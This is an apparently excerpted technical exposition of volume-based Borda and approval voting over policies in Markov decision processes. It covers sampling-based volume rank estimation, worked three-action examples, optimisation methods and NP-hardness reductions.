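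Estimating a body's volume by putting it in a box and counting how many random points of the box land inside it fails in high dimension. A ball fills about 0.25% of the cube around it in 10 dimensions, but only about 2 parts in 10⁷⁰ in 100 dimensions, so no feasible sample would hit it. *Gaussian Cooling and O∗(n³) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume* (Cousins and Vempala, 2014) describes how the 1991 algorithm instead uses a sequence of convex bodies that starts with a small ball inside the target and ends with the target itself. The algorithm estimates the ratio of volumes between neighbouring bodies by sampling points with a random walk. Each ratio needs only a moderate sample if the neighbours do not differ too much in volume. Multiplying the ratios by the known volume of the ball gives an estimate of the target's volume.

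Randomness is essential if the algorithm can learn about the body only by testing whether points belong to it. *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) contrasts the 1991 result with exponential lower bounds for deterministic algorithms in that setting. An occupancy polytope, however, comes with an explicit list of constraints. For such polytopes, *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* (2018) notes that the known hardness result covers only exact computation, so a fast deterministic approximation might exist.

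Many of the rules for choosing a policy require the inverse of F_i, the return v at which the volume rank reaches a given level q. Binary search finds it. With q = 0.9 in the three-action example, the search begins with the interval from 0 to 1:

| Return tested | Volume rank | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 0.969 | 0.75 to 0.875 |
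| 0.8125 | 0.930 | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

Each test halves the interval, so ten tests locate v to within about 0.001. The exact answer is 1 − √0.05, or about 0.776.

### Current sampling methods

A volume rank is a ratio of two volumes, so one can estimate it without knowing either. The estimate is the fraction of N policies, drawn uniformly from the polytope, that agent i ranks no higher than π. If the draws are independent, its standard error is √(F(1 − F)/N) in any dimension, where F is the true rank. For F = 0.9 and N = 500,000, that is about 0.0004. Drawing the policies is the difficult part, because the random walk has to run until its position is nearly independent of its starting point.

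Theorists usually measure how much work sampling takes by the number of membership queries, each of which checks whether one point lies in the body. They express this number in terms of the dimension n and ignore constant and logarithmic factors. For volume estimation, *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS* (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020) reduced the general bound from n⁴/ε², which dated from 2003, to n^3.5/ε². It also gave a method for polytopes with m inequalities that takes time m·n^c/ε², with c below 3.7.

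Liu and colleagues have since reached n³/ε² queries for every convex body. The bottleneck was rounding. This step changes coordinates to make a long, thin body about equally wide in all directions, so that a random walk can cross it quickly. They round any convex body with about n³ queries and prove that no algorithm can do so with substantially fewer. The best lower bound they cite for volume estimation is about n², so a method that avoids full rounding might still be faster.

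Sampling alone takes fewer queries than estimating a volume. According to Liu and colleagues, about n^2.5 queries are now enough to sample a point from a general log-concave distribution without a good starting point. Once the body has been rounded, *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives a figure of about n² queries for each further point. For the warehouse polytope, with n = 1,215, n² is about 1.5 million and n³ about 1.8 billion. These figures are only rough, because the omitted factors can be large.

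Algorithms that use the list of constraints directly can be faster. *Polytope Sampling at the Speed of Isoperimetry* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that samples from a polytope with m constraints in about m iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Each iteration takes time proportional to m·n^(ω − 1), where ω is the exponent of fast matrix multiplication, currently about 2.37. When m is proportional to n, the method improves on all earlier running times by a factor of at least about n^⅔. The warehouse polytope has 1,458 inequalities in 1,215 dimensions, so m is 1.2n and n^⅔ is about 114. This is a theoretical bound, and the actual speed will depend on the implementation.

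### Returns in high dimension

Sampling becomes less informative when most policies give an agent nearly the same return. Consider a process with 243 states, as in the warehouse problem, where every action leads to each state with equal probability. Every policy then visits all states equally often. Alamdari and colleagues use processes of this type in their hardness proofs. Suppose there are two actions and an agent receives a reward of 1 for its favoured action in each state and 0 for the other.

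The probability of the favoured action can take any value between 0 and 1 in each state, independently of the other states. The polytope is therefore a cube of 243 dimensions, and a random policy draws 243 independent uniform numbers. The agent's return is their mean. A uniform number between 0 and 1 has mean ½ and standard deviation 1/√12, so the return has mean ½ and standard deviation

1/√(12 × 243) = 1/√2916 = 1/54, or about 0.0185.

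The distribution is close to normal, so a volume rank of 0.9 lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. This corresponds to a return of 0.5 + 1.28/54, or about 0.524, which is barely more than the ½ the agent would get if both actions always had equal probability.

Other agents in the same process may need much higher returns for the same rank. If an agent cares equally about k of the states and not at all about the others, its return is the mean of k uniform numbers.

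| States the agent cares about | Standard deviation of return | Return at volume rank 0.9 | Return at volume rank 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 243 | 0.019 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

With two states, the cube is a square and F is the same as in the three-action example. A policy that every agent places in its top tenth thus guarantees 90% of the maximum to an agent who cares about one state, but only 52% to an agent who cares about all of them. One defence is that a return of 0.524 is better than what nine in ten policies would give the second agent. This defence depends on whether uniform volume is the right way to measure how many policies there are.

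For the agent with 243 favoured actions, volume rank hardly changes near the top of the range of returns. Only about one policy in 35 million gives this agent a return above 0.6, so its volume rank is about 0.99999997 at a return of 0.6 and 1 at a return of 1. For an agent who cares about a single state, a fall in return from 1 to 0.6 lowers the volume rank by 0.4. Under a rule that adds up volume ranks, almost any gain to someone else would therefore outweigh the same fall in return for the agent with 243 favoured actions.

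Among 500,000 random policies, the best return for the agent with 243 favoured actions is typically about 0.59. The sample therefore shows that very few policies have returns between 0.59 and 1, but not how volume rank is spread over that range. In their experiment, Alamdari and colleagues fit a generalised logistic curve to 500,000 sampled policies, so the shape of the curve determines the rank of any return above the best one sampled.

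That shape can make a large relative difference. An ordinary logistic curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts about one policy in 18,000 above a return of 0.6, around 2,000 times the true share. The resulting error in the volume rank is less than 0.0001, negligible in a sum of ranks. The choice of curve matters more when a rule depends on the return at which an agent reaches an extreme rank such as 0.999999, because the logistic curve would put that return much too high.

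Sampling in stages avoids extrapolation but takes more computation. The policies that give the agent a return of at least 0.54 form a smaller polytope, defined by one more linear inequality. One can sample from this polytope, find the fraction of policies with returns above a higher threshold, and repeat the process with the policies above that threshold. Multiplying the fractions gives the share of all policies above the last threshold, just as volume estimation does with nested bodies. In this example, fewer than one policy in 10⁴⁴ has a return above ¾, so reaching that level would take about 45 stages if each stage kept a tenth of the remaining volume.

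### Earlier uses of area in spatial voting

Political scientists had replaced counts with areas decades earlier. Spatial voting models represent alternatives as points in a space of issues, usually a plane. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it.

Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, proposed scoring an alternative by the area of the points that each voter ranks below it, summed over voters. On an unbounded plane these areas are infinite, so they instead used the area of the points that each voter ranks above the alternative and chose the alternative with the smallest total. On a bounded set the two versions agree, because each voter's two areas add up to the area of the whole set.

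In a plane, a voter whose ideal point is at distance r from an alternative prefers every point in a disc of area πr² to it. Minimising the total area therefore means minimising the sum of squared distances, so the winner is the mean of the ideal points. On a line, the preferred set has length 2r, so the winner is the median voter's ideal point. Adding a dimension to the space of alternatives can therefore change the winner, even if all the ideal points still lie on a line.

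Cutting off part of the space can also change the result. In an example from Feld and Grofman, four voters have their ideal point at 0, two at 10 and one at 15. If every point on the line is available, the total length that voters prefer to the alternative at 0 is 2 × 20 + 30 = 70, and the total for the one at 10 is 4 × 20 + 10 = 90, so 0 wins with the smaller total. If only the points from 0 to 15 are available, the totals become 2 × 15 + 15 = 45 and 4 × 10 + 5 = 45. Feld and Grofman name 10 as the new winner, although these lengths give a tie. Either way, 0 loses its lead although no voter's preferences have changed. They concluded that the Borda count is suitable only when the set of alternatives is unambiguous. The occupancy polytope partly meets this condition, since the states, actions and transition probabilities determine its boundaries.

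A second approach uses majority votes. *Stability and Centrality of Legislative Choice in the Spatial Context* (Grofman, Owen and colleagues, 1987) defines the Copeland winner as the alternative that defeats or ties the greatest number of others, and gives an algorithm for finding it among infinitely many alternatives. *The Shapley–Owen Value and the Strength of Small Winsets* (Feld, Godfrey and Grofman, 2014) defines the winset of a point as the set of points that a majority prefers to it. The spatial counterpart of the Copeland winner is the strong point, the point whose winset has the smallest area.

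In the plane, the strong point is a weighted average of the voters' ideal points. With three voters, the weights are proportional to the angles of the triangle that their ideal points form. The area of any other point's winset exceeds that of the strong point's winset by π times the squared distance between the two points. Feld and colleagues credit this result to Shapley and Owen. For a long time the calculation was too demanding for large electorates, but *Applications of Shapley-Owen Values and the Spatial Copeland Winner* (Godfrey, Grofman and Feld, 2011) describes an algorithm that can handle a body the size of the U.S. House of Representatives.

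Feld and colleagues find that laboratory committees voting on one proposal after another tend to reach outcomes with small winsets. They argue that a point with a small winset is hard to replace because few proposals can beat it. But the evidence does not isolate the effect of area, because winset area increases steadily with distance from the strong point, and any process that draws committees towards that point would produce the same pattern.

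In the three-action example, the winset of a policy follows directly from its volume ranks. The three agents' returns always add up to 1.5, so a random policy can't be better for all three agents or worse for all three. Ignoring ties, either one or two agents prefer it to a given policy π. If w is the share of the triangle that beats π by two votes to one, the expected number of agents who prefer the random policy is 1 + w. Each agent prefers it with probability 1 minus the volume rank of π, so the expected number is also 3 minus the sum of the three volume ranks. Therefore

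w = 2 − (sum of the volume ranks of π)

The uniform policy has a volume rank of ½ with each agent, so w = 2 − 1½ = ½, matching the earlier count of orderings. The policy (⅓, ⅔, 0) gives returns of ⅔, ⅔ and ⅙, with volume ranks of 7/9, 7/9 and 1/18, so only 7/18 of the triangle beats it. In this example, the policy with the smallest winset therefore also has the largest sum of volume ranks. The two policies can differ in other problems. Feld and Grofman show that the Borda winner can lie far from the Copeland winner in the spatial model.

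## Borda count by volume

Alamdari and colleagues adapt the Borda count to policies by adding up volume ranks instead of points for lower-ranked candidates. With n agents, the score of a policy is

B(π) = F_1(J_1(π)) + F_2(J_2(π)) + … + F_n(J_n(π))

and the rule chooses a policy with the highest score. Each agent contributes between 0 and 1.

On a finite list, the same formula gives the same ranking as the ordinary Borda count. Suppose there are m candidates and no ties, and we draw one of them at random instead of a policy from the polytope. If a candidate earns p points from an agent, the agent ranks p other candidates below it. Counting the candidate itself, p + 1 of the m candidates are ranked no higher, so the agent's term is (p + 1)/m. Adding these terms over all agents ranks the candidates by their Borda totals.

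As the grid gets finer, a policy's average Borda points per rival policy approach its volume score. In the three-action example, the policy (¼, ¾, 0) earned 22 points against 14 rivals on the grid of quarters, an average of 22/14 = 1.571. The average rises to 70/44 = 1.591 on a grid of eighths and 244/152 = 1.605 on a grid of sixteenths, compared with a volume score of 1.625.

By the definition of volume rank, a fraction q of the polytope has a rank of at most q for any given agent, so a policy drawn uniformly at random has an average rank of ½ for each agent. Its average score is therefore n/2, and the best policy must score at least that much. The winner is also Pareto optimal. F_i increases strictly between returns of 0 and 1, so a policy that was better for one agent and worse for none would score higher.

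### The three-action example

All three agents have F(v) = 2v² up to v = ½ and F(v) = 1 − 2(1 − v)² above it. The uniform policy gives every agent a return of ½. Agent 1's return exceeds ½ by (a − c)/2, agent 2's by (b − a)/2 and agent 3's by (c − b)/2, so the three differences add up to 0. When an agent's return is ½ + x, the volume rank is ½ + 2x − 2x² for positive x and ½ + 2x + 2x² for negative x.

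When we add the three ranks, the 2x terms cancel. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are above ½ by p and q, so that agent 3 is below it by p + q. The score is then

1.5 − 2p² − 2q² + 2(p + q)² = 1.5 + 4pq = 1.5 + (a − c)(b − a)

If only one agent is above ½, the signs reverse and the score is at most 1.5. The best policy therefore puts two agents above ½ by making the third worse off.

If agent 3 loses, then b ≥ a ≥ c. Moving probability from C equally to A and B increases a − c and leaves b − a unchanged, so c = 0 at the maximum. The product is then a(1 − 2a), which is largest at a = ¼, where it equals ⅛. The maximum score is 1.625, at (¼, ¾, 0).

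| Policy | Agent 1's rank | Agent 2's rank | Agent 3's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¼, ¾, 0) | 0.719 | 0.875 | 0.031 | 1.625 |
| (⅓, ⅔, 0) | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.056 | 1.611 |
| (½, ½, 0) | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 1.500 |
| B | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.500 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 |

Agent 3 gets a return of ⅛ and prefers about 97% of all policies to the winner. The rotated policies (0, ¼, ¾) and (¾, 0, ¼) have the same score but leave agents 1 and 2 worst off, respectively. The agents are in symmetric positions, but every winning policy treats them unequally, and a tie-break decides which agent is worst off.

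This happens because the more return an agent loses, the less each further loss lowers its rank. At the uniform policy, each agent's rank changes by 2 per unit of return. Once agent 3's return has dropped to ⅛, its rank changes by only ½ per unit, because few policies are that bad for it. The rates for agents 1 and 2 have also fallen, but only to 1.5 and 1. Concentrating the loss on one agent therefore gives a higher sum of ranks. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, observed the same tendency when a limited budget is divided among goals with S-shaped payoffs. In the best allocation, each goal is generally either fully exploited or abandoned.

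The extra 0.125 probably does not reflect any benefit to the agents as a group. Their returns add up to 1.5 under every policy. If they drew one of the three winning policies at random, each agent's expected return would be (⅝ + ¾ + ⅛)/3 = ½, the same as under the uniform policy. Agents who care about expected return would be indifferent between the two, yet the lottery has an expected score of 1.625 and the uniform policy has a score of 1.5.

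### Convex optimisation

If every agent's return is above the peak of its return distribution, the score is a sum of concave functions, which standard methods can maximise in polynomial time. Alamdari and colleagues use this in three steps:

1. Estimate F_i for each agent and find the return at which its distribution peaks.
2. Require every agent's return to be at least at its peak. Each requirement is a linear inequality, so a linear program can check whether any policy meets them all.
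3. Maximise the score over the policies that do.

In their experiment, they also replaced the concave part of each F_i with straight-line segments, which turns the third step into a linear program. Each agent gets a variable that may not exceed any of the lines at the agent's return. Maximising the sum of these variables pushes each one up to the lowest line.

The second step shows only that some policy lies above all the peaks. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the best policy does too, but this assumption fails in the three-action example. Every agent's distribution peaks at ½ and the returns add up to 1.5, so only the uniform policy, which gives each agent a return of exactly ½, reaches all three peaks. The check succeeds, and the method returns this policy, whose score of 1.5 is no better than that of the average random policy.

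Changing the rewards can make the method exact or leave it with no candidate policies. The table compares the example with two other groups of three agents choosing among the same three actions.

| Agents' rewards | F(v) | Best policy | Best score | Uniform policy's score | Convex method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 1 − (1 − v)² | uniform | 1.667 | 1.667 | finds the best policy |
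| (1, ½, 0), (0, 1, ½), (½, 0, 1) | S-shaped | (¼, ¾, 0) and rotations | 1.625 | 1.5 | returns the uniform policy |
| (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) | v² | A, B or C | 2 | 1.333 | finds no policy above all peaks |

Agents in the first group each want one action, and the rule divides the probability equally. In the last group, each agent objects to one action. The rule chooses one of those actions outright, which gives two agents their best result and the third its worst. The sum of returns is constant within each group, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of F.

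In the warehouse experiment, Alamdari and colleagues computed the Borda policies by the convex method, which requires every agent to reach its peak and so rules out outcomes like agent 3's in advance. Some of the evenness they report for the Borda count may therefore come from this method.

### Bounding the best score

Computing an upper bound on the score is one way to find out how much the convex method has missed. Udell and Boyd give a method for maximising any sum of S-shaped functions over a convex set. Their definition of S-shaped includes the cumulative distribution function of every single-peaked distribution on a bounded range, so it covers volume ranks. Here the variables are the agents' returns, and the combinations of returns that policies can achieve form a convex set.

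The method replaces each S-shaped function with its concave envelope, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. The envelope starts as a straight line from the lower end of the curve and joins the curve where the line touches it. For the F of the three-action example, the line has a slope of 1.172 and touches the curve at a return of 0.707. Maximising the sum of the envelopes is a concave problem, and its optimum is an upper bound on the true one. Since the three returns add up to 1.5, the bound is 1.172 × 1.5, or about 1.757. The uniform policy reaches this bound in the concave problem, but its true score is 1.5, so the best true score is between 1.5 and 1.757.

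To narrow the gap, the method splits the range of one variable and computes tighter envelopes on each part. Suppose it splits agent 3's return at ½. For returns below ½, the envelope is the straight line from (0, 0) to (½, ½), and the relaxed problem has its optimum at about (0.27, 0.73, 0). The bound for this part is 1.733, and that policy's true score is 1.624, just below the maximum of 1.625. The part with returns above ½ still has a bound of 1.757, so proving that 1.625 is the maximum takes more splits. The method discards a part once its upper bound falls below a score already found.

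Udell and Boyd tested the method on an auction with 36 goods, where the bidder's chance of winning each good was an S-shaped function of the bid, and came within 0.01 of the optimum after solving 17 concave problems. Their general worst-case limit on the number of problems is far higher, above 10³⁰ for ten agents with the F of the three-action example and a total error of 0.01. The test is also weak evidence of how fast the method would be for policies, because a single budget links the bids in an auction, which makes its structure simpler than that of most decision processes.

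### The mixed-integer program

Alamdari and colleagues' second method does not require the agents to be above their peaks. It rounds each return down to a multiple of a step size ε, then uses a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the policy with the best rounded score.

The preparation consists of estimating F_i(ε), F_i(2ε), and so on up to F_i(1), which takes 1/ε volume computations per agent. The program then has a variable a_{i,k} for each agent i and level k, which must be 0 or 1, and the constraint

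a_{i,k} · kε ≤ J_i(π)

This allows a_{i,k} to be 1 only if agent i's return is at least kε. The objective is to maximise the sum of

a_{i,k} · [ F_i(kε) − F_i((k − 1)ε) ]

over all agents and levels. Each level is worth the increase in volume rank since the level before. None of these increases is negative, so the solver can set a_{i,k} to 1 at every level the agent reaches. The increases then add up to the volume rank of the rounded return.

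With ε = ¼ in the three-action example, the four levels have ranks of ⅛, ½, ⅞ and 1, so reaching them adds ⅛, ⅜, ⅜ and ⅛ to the score. The best policy, (¼, ¾, 0), gives returns of ⅝, ¾ and ⅛, which round down to ½, ¾ and 0, so its rounded score is only 0.5 + 0.875 + 0 = 1.375. Rounding does not change the uniform policy's score of 1.5, which is the highest rounded score. With ε = ⅛, all three returns of (¼, ¾, 0) fall exactly on levels, and the program finds the maximum of 1.625. A smaller step does not always give a better policy, since with ε = 0.1 the program finds (0.2, 0.8, 0), whose score is 1.62.

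Several policies can share the highest rounded score, and some may not be Pareto optimal. The last step therefore chooses a Pareto optimal policy among them, for example by maximising the sum of the rescaled returns while keeping every agent at its level. This reintroduces a comparison of scales, but only to break ties.

The chosen policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least the highest rounded score of any policy. As Alamdari and colleagues point out, this does not mean that the policy achieves a fraction 1 − ε of the maximum score. A small difference in return can make a large difference in rank. For example, the agent with 243 favoured actions has returns with a standard deviation of 1/54, and a policy with a return of 0.4999 has a rank of almost ½ with this agent. With ε = 0.1, the return rounds down to 0.4, where the rank is about one in 35 million, so the policy's rounded score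 from this agent is almost zero. Near the peak, this agent's rank rises by about 21.5 per unit of return, so keeping the rounding loss below 0.01 would take about 2,150 levels.

Spacing the levels equally in rank would solve this problem. Level k would lie at the return F_i⁻¹(kε), and each level would be worth ε. Rounding would lose less than ε in rank per agent, so the policy found would score within nε of the maximum. Since the maximum is at least n/2, the shortfall would be at most 2ε times the maximum. Limiting the loss to 0.01 per agent would take only 100 levels, however steep F_i is. The first line of the published algorithm computes F_i⁻¹(kε), but the program that follows uses F_i(kε).

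### Is the rule hard to compute?

Neither method is guaranteed to find the volume Borda winner in polynomial time. The convex method may search the wrong region, and solving a mixed-integer program can take exponential time. In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues left the complexity of finding the winner open. They suspect that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check) because it resembles the problem that Udell and Boyd studied.

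Udell and Boyd prove that maximising a sum of S-shaped functions is NP-hard in general. They start from a known NP-hard problem, finding a list of zeros and ones that satisfies a set of linear equations. They let each variable x take any value from 0 to 1 and maximise the sum of x(x − 1) subject to the equations. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so the maximum is 0 exactly when the equations have a solution in zeros and ones. The function x(x − 1) counts as S-shaped because their definition includes functions that are convex throughout.

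One equation is enough to make such problems hard. *Convexification of a Separable Function over a Polyhedral Ground Set* (2025) minimises the sum of x − x^κ over variables between 0 and 1, where κ is any fixed number above 1. The only other constraint is that a weighted sum of the variables equals a given total. The minimum is 0 exactly when some subset of the weights adds up to that total, and deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard. If the variables must instead be non-negative and add up to 1, there is a polynomial-time algorithm, so the difficulty depends on the feasible set as well as on the functions.

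These proofs do not carry over directly to volume Borda, because they rely on choosing the functions and the constraints separately. In a Markov decision process, the polytope and the agent's rewards together determine F_i. Adding a constraint to encode a hard problem changes the shape of the polytope and therefore every agent's volume ranks. F_i also never decreases, unlike x(x − 1). A hardness proof would have to construct a decision process whose volume ranks penalise fractional solutions.

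No proof in either direction seems to have appeared by October 2026. The abstract of another draft of *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* claims that the general problem is NP-hard even to approximate. But volume Borda is easy to approximate roughly if one can sample from the polytope. A random policy scores n/2 on average and no policy scores more than n, so repeated draws soon produce one with about half the maximum score. This is better than the factor of 1/e (about 37%) that follows from quantile fairness, although quantile fairness also protects each agent individually.

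The amount of computation depends more on the number of agents than on the number of states. One could space levels equally in rank, try every combination of one level per agent, and use a linear program to check whether some policy reaches it. With 100 levels, this takes about a million linear programs for three agents and about 10²⁰ for ten, regardless of the number of states. For a fixed number of agents, the work therefore grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided that the volume ranks are accurate. If close approximation is NP-hard, the hard cases must have many agents.

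## Approval and plurality voting by volume

The Borda score depends on an agent's whole return distribution, whereas approval voting needs only one point on it. In the rule that Alamdari and colleagues call α-approval, agent i approves a policy π when

F_i(J_i(π)) ≥ α

and the policy with the most approvals wins. Each agent therefore approves a share 1 − α of the polytope's volume. At α = 0.9, for example, agents approve their top tenth of policies.

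The paper describes the approved policies as an agent's "top α fraction", which conflicts with this formula. That phrase would mean that agents approve 90% of all policies at α = 0.9 and every policy at α = 1. Only the formula fits the paper's other claims, such as the claim that plurality is the case α = 1.

On a finite list of m candidates, the formula gives the ordinary k-approval rule when α = (m − k + 1)/m. Each of an agent's top k candidates has at least m − k others below it, so it is ranked at least as high as m − k + 1 candidates, counting itself. The value of α is 1 for plurality and ⅔ for 2-approval with three candidates.

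### The three-action example

The three agents' returns always add up to 1.5, so at least one agent gets ½ or less. A return of ½ has a volume rank of ½, so all three can approve the same policy only if α is at most ½. At α = ½, the uniform policy is the only one they all approve.

To find the highest α at which two agents can approve the same policy, take two-thirds of agent 1's return and one-third of agent 2's:

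⅔(a + ½b) + ⅓(b + ½c) = ⅔a + ⅔b + ⅙c

This is at most ⅔, so the lower of the two returns is also at most ⅔. The policy (⅓, ⅔, 0) gives both agents exactly ⅔, a return with a volume rank of 1 − 2 · (⅓)² = 7/9. By symmetry, the same limit applies to the other two pairs. When the approval threshold is above 7/9, no policy gets more than one approval.

| α | Return needed | Most approvals | Winning policies |
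|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.4 | 3 | 12% of the triangle |
| ½ | 0.5 | 3 | the uniform policy |
| 0.68 | 0.6 | 2 | 8% of the triangle |
| 7/9 | ⅔ | 2 | (⅓, ⅔, 0) and its rotations |
| 0.9 | 0.776 | 1 | 30% of the triangle |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A, B and C |

At α = 0.9, the agents' top tenths don't overlap, so together they cover 30% of the triangle, and every policy in them ties for first place.

The result can change abruptly with α. Three agents approve the uniform policy at α = ½, but none do at α = 0.51, where policies that two agents approve win. The rule also doesn't measure how far a policy falls short of an agent's approval. At α = 0.68, agents 1 and 2 approve both (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (⅓, 8/15, 2/15), although agent 3's return is 0.2 from the first and 0.3 from the second.

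### Who sets the threshold

In ordinary approval voting, voters decide how many candidates to approve. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) keeps this feature while allowing the candidates to form a polytope. Each voter has a utility function and a personal threshold, and approves every candidate whose utility reaches the threshold. In the paper's notation, α is the share of voters who must approve a candidate before society accepts it, not a volume rank.

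Dong and colleagues show that a cut-off on the share of approving voters is the only kind of rule that satisfies four conditions. The most important is that the rule's verdict on a candidate may not depend on the other candidates. The rule must also treat voters equally, treat candidates equally when every voter values them equally, and never penalize a candidate for an extra approval.

Volume-based approval lacks this independence, because an agent's threshold depends on the other policies in the polytope. Suppose the three-action example gains a fourth action, D, with a reward of 0 for everyone. The policies that agent 1 prefers to B now form a tetrahedron at corner A that extends along the whole edge to B and half of each edge to C and D, so they take up 1 · ½ · ½ = ¼ of the volume. A return of ½ therefore has a volume rank of ¾ instead of ½, and the same holds for the other two agents.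 At α = 0.7, no agent approved (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) before, but all three approve it once D is available.

With personal thresholds, adding D would not change any approvals unless agents moved their thresholds. However, someone would have to ask the agents for their thresholds, because an agent's behaviour shows which policy it considers best but not which policies it would accept. Setting one volume threshold for all agents avoids the need to ask.

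### Plurality over policies

At α = 1, an agent approves only policies that give it the highest possible return, so plurality needs no measure of volume. If each agent has a single best policy, different from every other agent's, these policies tie with one vote each. In the warehouse experiment, Alamdari and colleagues found that plurality served one randomly selected agent and ignored almost all the others.

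Agents have many optimal policies when they care about only a few states. Finding the plurality winner then means finding the largest group of agents who all share an optimal policy. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard by a reduction from the maximum independent set problem. That problem is to find a graph's largest independent set, which is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them.

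The reduction turns a graph into a decision process as follows:

1. Each edge becomes a state, and every action leads to each state with equal probability, so all policies visit the states equally often.
2. Each state has two actions, one for each endpoint of the edge.
3. Each vertex becomes an agent, which receives a reward of 1 whenever the policy picks its vertex and 0 otherwise.

An agent gets its highest return only if the policy picks its vertex with probability 1 at every edge that touches that vertex. Two agents joined by an edge can't both get their highest return, so the agents that do always form an independent set. Conversely, for any independent set, a policy can pick the set's vertex at every edge that touches the set and choose arbitrarily elsewhere. Every agent in the set then gets its highest return, so the highest plurality score equals the size of the largest independent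 set.

For example, a graph has three vertices in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, and the process has two states and three agents. A policy that picks vertex 1 in the first state and vertex 3 in the second satisfies agents 1 and 3. A policy that picks vertex 2 in both states satisfies only agent 2, so plurality chooses the first policy.

Even a rough approximation is hard to find. Alamdari and colleagues conclude from a theorem by Johan Håstad that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction 1/n^(½ − ε) of the highest score for n agents, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. Håstad's theorem also gives the stronger limit of 1/n^(1 − ε) if P ≠ NP is replaced by an assumption about randomised algorithms that never make errors.

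*Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007) later removed the need for that assumption by proving that it is NP-hard to approximate the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, within a factor of n^(1 − ε). Swapping edges and non-edges turns cliques into independent sets, so the limit of 1/n^(1 − ε) holds for plurality if P ≠ NP. In the worst case, an efficient algorithm can then do hardly any better than running one agent's best policy, which guarantees a fraction 1/n because it earns at least one vote out of at most n.

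Plurality is also sensitive to tiny changes in rewards. Suppose agent 1 in the three-vertex example gains a reward of 0.01 for picking vertex 2 in the second state. It then no longer shares an optimal policy with agent 3, and the highest plurality score drops from 2 to 1. The change is very small by volume, however. Let x be the probability of picking vertex 1 in the first state and y the probability of picking vertex 2 in the second. Agent 1 prefers a policy to the old winner only if x + 0.01y > 1, and these policies form a triangle with an area of 0.005. The old winner still has a volume rank of 0.995 with agent 1, so it keeps both approvals at α = 0.99.

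### Why approval is hard above 7/8

Lowering α slightly makes the rule less fragile but doesn't make the winner easy to find. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding an α-approval winner is NP-hard for every α above 7/8. Their proof starts from MAX-2SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable to satisfy as many clauses as possible from a given list, where a clause is a condition such as "x or not y".

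The construction turns each variable into a state with the actions "true" and "false", and every action again leads to each state with equal probability. A policy gives each variable a probability of being true. The clause "x or y" becomes three agents, one for each way of satisfying it: both true, only x true, and only y true. Each agent receives a reward of 1 in the states for x and y whenever the policy chooses the value in that agent's assignment. If a clause negates a variable, that variable's values are reversed.

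Let v₁ and v₂ be the probabilities of the two values an agent wants. Up to scale, its return is v₁ + v₂, which runs from 0 to 2. If a policy is drawn uniformly from the polytope, v₁ and v₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so (v₁, v₂) is a uniformly random point in the unit square. The points with v₁ + v₂ above 3/2 form a right triangle in one corner, with two sides of length ½ and area ½ · ½ · ½ = ⅛, so F(3/2) = ⅞. After rescaling, this is the same F as in the three-action example, where a return of ¾ had a volume rank of ⅞.

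When α is above 7/8, an agent approves only if v₁ + v₂ is above 3/2. Both probabilities are at most 1, so each must be above ½. Rounding every probability above ½ up to 1 and the rest down to 0 therefore gives an approving agent both values it wants, which satisfies its clause. Any two of a clause's three agents want opposite values for at least one variable, so at most one of the three can approve. The number of approvals is therefore at most the number of clauses the rounded assignment satisfies.

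Conversely, any assignment is a deterministic policy. For each clause it satisfies, one agent gets the maximum of 2 and approves. The highest number of approvals therefore equals the highest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. The proof uses only rewards of 0 and 1 and an exact formula for every F, so the difficulty does not come from computing volumes.

An example with four clauses on two variables shows what happens at lower values of α. The clauses are "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", and every assignment satisfies exactly three of them. The 12 agents divide into four groups of three, one group for each assignment.

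| α | A best policy | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| up to ½ | x and y each true with probability ½ | 12 |
| above ½, up to 7/8 | x certainly true, y true with probability ½ | 6 |
| above 7/8 | x and y certainly true | 3 |

At α = 7/8, the policy in the second row gives a return of exactly 3/2 to the agents who want both variables true and to those who want only x true. Both groups approve, so the number of approvals no longer equals the number of satisfied clauses.

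Adding more agents extends the hardness to lower values of α. For each variable, the construction adds M agents who care only that it is true and M who care only that it is false, where M exceeds the number of clause agents. Such an agent's volume rank for a policy is the probability that the policy gives the agent's preferred value. If α is above ½, at most M of each variable's 2M new agents can approve a policy, and M approve only if the policy makes the variable true with probability at least α or at most 1 − α. The clause agents are too few to make up for losing M approvals, so the best policy must meet this condition for every variable.

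Now suppose one of the values that a clause agent wants has probability at most 1 − α. The agent's return is then at most 2 − α. To approve, it needs a return of at least 2 − √(2(1 − α)), which exceeds 2 − α when α² + 2α > 2, that is, when α > √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732. For such α, both values that an approving clause agent wants have probability at least α, and the rest of the proof works as before.

### Between the easy and hard cases

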